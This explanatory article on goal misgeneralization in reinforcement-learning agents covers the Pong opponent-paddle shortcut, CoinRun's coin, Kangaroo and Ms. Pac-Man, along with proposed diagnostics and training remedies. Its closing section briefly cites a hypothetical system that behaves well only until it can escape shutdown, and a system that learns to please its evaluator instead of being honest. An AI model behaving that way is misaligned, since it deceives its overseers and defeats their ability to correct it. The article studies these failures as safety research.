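Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can play from written instructions without training on a game's reward. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on 20 ordinary Atari games, which paused while the model chose its moves. Reinforcement learning agents trained for a single game ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where the team could compare them. The vision-language models answered 47–74% of questions about objects' motion correctly, though the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team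 used to judge failures, reached 93%. *AtariBench* did not include Pong, but in *VS-Bench* (2025), many earlier models scored no points against Pong's built-in opponent. No one seems to have published a test of such models on altered Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to test whether the models' general knowledge helps them adapt. LazyEnemy would be informative only for a model that can already play Pong, because the score of a model that loses every point cannot fall any further.

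## What the failures say about agents that learn the wrong objective

In their 2024 concept-bottleneck paper, Delfosse and colleagues in Darmstadt call the Pong failure "goal misalignment", meaning that an agent pursues a side-goal that matched the intended goal only during training. When they released HackAtari, they switched to the more common term, goal misgeneralization, and showed Pong next to CoinRun, the best-known example of the problem. The label matters because AI safety researchers worry more about a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal than about one that stops working.

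### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin at the far right of the level. For *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to random places that the player could still reach. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but usually went straight past the coin.

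The scores alone would have overstated how well the agents had learned to seek the coin. The preprint *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it 55.5% of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. A normally trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it avoided monsters and lava more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been hitting the coins by accident.

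Varying the coin's position a little during training made agents more likely to go to it. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agents ran past it to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went to coins anywhere in the level.

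Without such variety, the reward doesn't distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. In a maze experiment, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Colour and shape had both predicted the reward in training, so the choice depended on the learning algorithm's bias towards one of them.

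### What counts as a goal

Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to an agent if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They don't assume that the agent has a goal stored somewhere in its network. An agent that acts at random has no objective in this sense. They also rule out the objective of "doing whatever this policy does", which would fit any agent perfectly.

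Even in CoinRun, the agent's objective is less clear than "reach the end of the level" suggests. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In an expanded 2022 version of the paper, with Langosco as first author, the team found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end wall and that a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. When the team let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned something like "move right", even though the critic it was trained with had learned something like "be at the wall".

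The 2022 version also includes a formal test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by two families of models, "agents" that try to reach some location and "devices" that react by a fixed rule to what is directly in front of them. For paths that led to the goal's old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced them. For paths from a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.067. The researchers had constructed these paths to represent each kind of failure, so the result shows that the test works in clear cases. They acknowledge that the test quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and it would be hard to apply to Pong.

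Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as capable if it can learn the goal there with little extra training compared with learning it from scratch. Their definition also requires that the agent's behaviour fit some other goal well.

One of their examples closely resembles the Pong failure. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than random play. It kept following even though its observations included the penalties it received.

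### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

When an agent trained by reinforcement learning does something its designers didn't want, there are at least three possible descriptions:

- Goal misgeneralization: the reward was right, and the agent is still skilful, but it uses its skill for something else.
- Capability misgeneralization: the agent no longer acts competently. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.
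- Reward misspecification: the reward itself pays for the wrong thing, and the agent collects it.

The agent's reward during a failure helps to identify whether the reward was misspecified. Koch and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well while behaving badly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

A wrong goal is hard to distinguish from lost skill because the score falls in both cases. In CoinRun, the team counted separately how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. The difference affects which remedy to choose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a learned measure of what is good. A better model of the world should reduce blunders, but could also make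 the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing if its measure of what is good is wrong.

It is also not always clear what counts as a low score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2022 CoinRun paper formally defines goal-directedness but not low reward. In Pong, PPO scores −12.6 on the LazyEnemy variant. That is poor compared with the 18.1 scored by agents trained on the variant, but about equal to the human average in the same experiment.

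### Pong: a wrong goal or a wrong estimate

Pong arguably belongs with CoinRun. The reward is correct, since an agent earns a point only by getting the ball past its opponent. During training, the height of the opponent's paddle is an almost perfect proxy for the height of the ball, but the two no longer match in LazyEnemy. The proxy also has features that Koch and colleagues expect to make agents more likely to learn one. It is available on every frame, whereas points are rare early in training, and it may be easier to see than the flickering ball.

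Shah and colleagues also use the term broadly enough to cover the Pong agent. They apply it to image classifiers that learned to look for rulers in photographs of skin tumours, and describe the misgeneralized goal as detecting rulers. By that standard, a Pong agent that places its paddle level with the opponent's has learned the goal of matching the opponent.

But the same behaviour could also mean that the agent is still trying to return the ball, to the extent that a small network tries to do anything, and is working out the ball's height from the wrong object. Delfosse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, although they also called the agents misaligned. Similarly, a driver who trusts a broken fuel gauge and runs out of petrol still wanted to get home, but was wrong about how much was in the tank.

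LazyEnemy can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the opponent stops at height 150 while the ball flies towards height 90. An agent whose goal is to match the opponent's height goes to 150, and so does an agent whose goal is to return the ball but which estimates the ball's height from the opponent's. Both miss the ball and get the same score.

NoEnemy is even less informative, although the score dropped further. With the opponent hidden, an agent can neither match its height nor use it to estimate the ball's height. Either kind of agent might then play at the level of random moves, but an agent might also do so if the strange input disrupted its network. Taken alone, the result looks most like lost skill.

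Two earlier findings somewhat favour the wrong-estimate explanation. To beat the computer opponent, an agent usually has to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, and an agent whose only objective was to match the opponent would have no reason to seek such shots. It might still hit some by accident, because the opponent lags slightly behind the ball. Also, when Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in one line of a Pong program, the program stopped losing performance on LazyEnemy without retraining. Its other rules were evidently suitable for returning the ball.

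But that edit also supports the case for goal misgeneralization, because it shows that the program was close to having the intended skill, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent really wanted to return the ball. A small network that turns four frames into a joystick move may have no separate goal and estimate, in which case the two descriptions differ only in wording. "Shortcut" is the safer term for Pong because it fits either way.

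### Measurements that would help

Before choosing between a wrong goal and a wrong estimate, researchers need to establish that the failing agents follow the opponent at all. The simplest way is to record two distances in LazyEnemy whenever the ball reaches the agent's side:

distance to opponent = |agent's height − opponent's height|

distance to ball = |agent's height − ball's height|

In the earlier worked example, the agent's paddle stopped at 142, the opponent stood at 150 and the ball arrived at 90, so the paddle was 8 pixels from the opponent and 52 from the ball. If the paddle is close to the opponent in nearly every miss, the agent is following the opponent. If both distances are large and vary widely, the new situation has probably disrupted its play.

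An opponent that moves at random, which Delfosse and colleagues include in JAXtari, would allow a finer measurement. With the two heights no longer correlated, a researcher could fit

agent's height ≈ a + b · ball's height + c · opponent's height

over many returns. A value of c near 1 with b near 0 would indicate that the agent copies the opponent, and the reverse would indicate that it follows the ball. Intermediate values would reveal a mixture, which might explain why PPO still won about eight points per game on LazyEnemy.

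No one seems to have published either measurement for Atari Pong. The Darmstadt papers report scores, importance maps and sample decisions, and they note that some moves look senseless.

Researchers would need further tests to tell a wrong goal from a wrong estimate. They could watch the agent while the ball is flying away from it, when it has no immediate need to know where the ball will arrive. If it stops shadowing the opponent then, matching the opponent is probably not its goal. Continued shadowing would be less informative, because training doesn't penalize it. Researchers could also train the agent briefly on LazyEnemy and compare its progress with that of a new agent. Quick recovery would show that the agent already had most of the intended skill, but not what its goal had been before.

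### Kangaroo and Ms. Pac-Man

Kangaroo agents that punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey are also doing something the game's designers didn't intend. But they do it in the original game and score well by it, so no change of circumstances has exposed a mistaken goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective designers intend, the one they build into the system, and the one that best describes its behaviour. The first two differ in Kangaroo, whereas in Pong they match and the agent's behaviour departs from the reward. Delfosse and colleagues also separate the two cases in their 2024 paper, listing Kangaroo under "ill-defined reward".

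Later results complicate this a little. After logical pretraining, Ye and colleagues' agents climbed and scored about nine times as many points as ordinary PPO agents. Climbing therefore raises the score too, over a long enough game, and the ordinary agents were also stuck with a mediocre way to earn points. They failed to explore, which is still not goal misgeneralization.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can have both problems. For example, designers might fix Kangaroo's reward so that it comes only from rescuing the joey, and still get an agent that has learned to walk to where the ladders used to be.

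The Ms. Pac-Man agents that fail in a new maze fit none of the three descriptions well. Saying that their goal is to follow the old route only repeats what they do, which is close to the empty objective that Koch and colleagues rule out. "Lost skill" fits better, since their scores fall most of the way to those of random play, but agents that had memorized a route never had a general skill at navigating mazes to lose. Koch and colleagues expect agents to memorize sequences of moves when training is too uniform. In their view, a goal can misgeneralize only after more robust skills have formed.

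*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a process, called policy confounding, that could produce such routes. An agent's policy determines what it sees, so a policy that always takes the same path creates correlations that wouldn't exist if the agent moved freely. If Ms. Pac-Man always enters a certain corridor after clearing the one before, her position alone indicates which pellets are left, and the network needs little information from the pellets themselves. Unlike the misleading correlation in Pong, which comes from the game's rule for the opponent, this one would come from the agent's own habits.

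Suau also shows that part of PPO helps against this. PPO adjusts its policy using the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. Moves that the agent already makes nearly every time are close to that average, so they get little further reinforcement. In Suau's experiments, training with the advantage improved play away from the usual paths. It can't be a complete cure, though, because the agents that failed in the new maze had also learned with PPO.

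The cases sort out roughly as follows.

| Case | Does the reward match the intention? | Skill during the failure | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Yes | Kept | Wrong goal |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | Yes | Partly kept | Shortcut, through a wrong goal or a wrong estimate |
| Pong, opponent hidden | Yes | Lost | Dependence on the opponent, or disrupted play |
| Kangaroo, original game | No | Kept | Misspecified reward, with poor exploration |
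| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | Yes | Mostly lost | Probably a memorized route |

### Finding a proxy

Pong and CoinRun both show that a proxy can be hard to detect. The agents had excellent scores in training, and importance maps didn't expose the problem. In CoinRun, the maps highlighted the end wall and sometimes the coin, but the researchers couldn't tell from them whether the coin mattered, so they had to move it to find out. Dillies and colleagues call the Pong shortcut "undetectable" for an agent that picks the right action in the training game, and say methods for finding such correlations automatically are still underexplored.

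In Pong, the team became suspicious after reading a decision tree, then confirmed the dependence by altering the game. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) follows the same sequence with SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. In its test game, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal in the top right corner, and the goal and lava never move. The readable tree helped reveal that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. After the agent was retrained with random positions, its new tree solved the varied levels and was still readable. This is weaker evidence than Pong that reading a policy uncovers unsuspected problems, because the grid game was designed to test for this kind of failure.

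An agent's own uncertainty seems to be a poor warning that it has learned the wrong objective. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a CoinRun agent that could ask an expert for its next move when it was unsure. The help raised its score even when it asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after finding no coin there, and hardly ever when it passed the coin in the middle of the level. A Pong agent that follows its opponent might likewise be confident while moving to the wrong position.

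### Preventing the wrong goal

More varied training worked in CoinRun, but its success can depend heavily on how often the unusual cases appear. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines this in theory and in grid-worlds. Ordinary training, including domain randomization, maximizes the average reward over all the training environments. If a proxy fails in only a few of them, an agent can follow it and still score very close to the best possible average.

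In the earlier calculation with one LazyEnemy game in ten, following the ball earned about 3 points per game more than following the opponent. With one in 100, following the ball averages 16.0 points and following the opponent averages 15.7, and an imperfect training process can easily miss a difference of 0.3 points.

The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst regret:

regret(π, e) = best achievable score in e − score of π in e

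where π is the policy and e the environment. Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. If 18.1 is the best achievable score on LazyEnemy, the agent that follows the opponent has a regret of 18.1 + 12.6 = 30.7 there, however rarely the variant comes up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In the grid-world experiments, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

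No one appears to have tried this on altered Atari games, and someone would still have to think to include a lazy opponent in the training environments.

Another approach lets an agent keep learning in new situations without reward information. The 2023 CoinRun preprint describes an agent called ACE that trained on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, and then learned in this way on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin, but the approach still depends on having examples in which the coin is not at the end of the level.

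Shah and colleagues wanted researchers to find out how often goals misgeneralize, since many of their examples came from experiments designed to produce the problem. They suggested varying features that had stayed fixed during training and estimating what fraction of those features lead to a wrong goal.

### From Pong to more capable systems

Pong is useful evidence partly because nobody designed it to mislead an agent. CoinRun's test worked because researchers knew which two goals they wanted to separate. In Pong, the correlation was already part of a commercial game from the 1970s, and researchers used it for about a decade before anyone reported the shortcut. This makes it more plausible that unnoticed proxies exist in other tasks, but one game can't show how common they are.

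The same problem can arise in systems of any size. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The paper applies the idea to systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Even if every evaluation during training is correct, a system may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of to be honest. The evaluator's verdict is then a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, and it matches the truth until the evaluator makes a mistake.

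Pong offers little evidence about the danger that makes goal misgeneralization a safety concern. Koch and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that merely fails, because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the minimum is −21, so an agent with the wrong goal can hardly do worse than one with no skill. The agent that followed a misleading partner between spheres is better evidence, since it did much worse than random play.

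The most serious scenarios also involve abilities that these Pong agents lack. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that knows people would shut it down for misbehaving and therefore behaves well until it can act freely. An agent that reacts to the last four frames can't form such a plan, and its good behaviour in training involves no deception. In an Alignment Forum post, Koch, Langosco and colleagues present their toy environments as a starting point for research in more complex and realistic ones. The Pong results support a similarly limited claim, that correct rewards and high scores don't establish what an agent has learned to do when correlations from training no longer hold.
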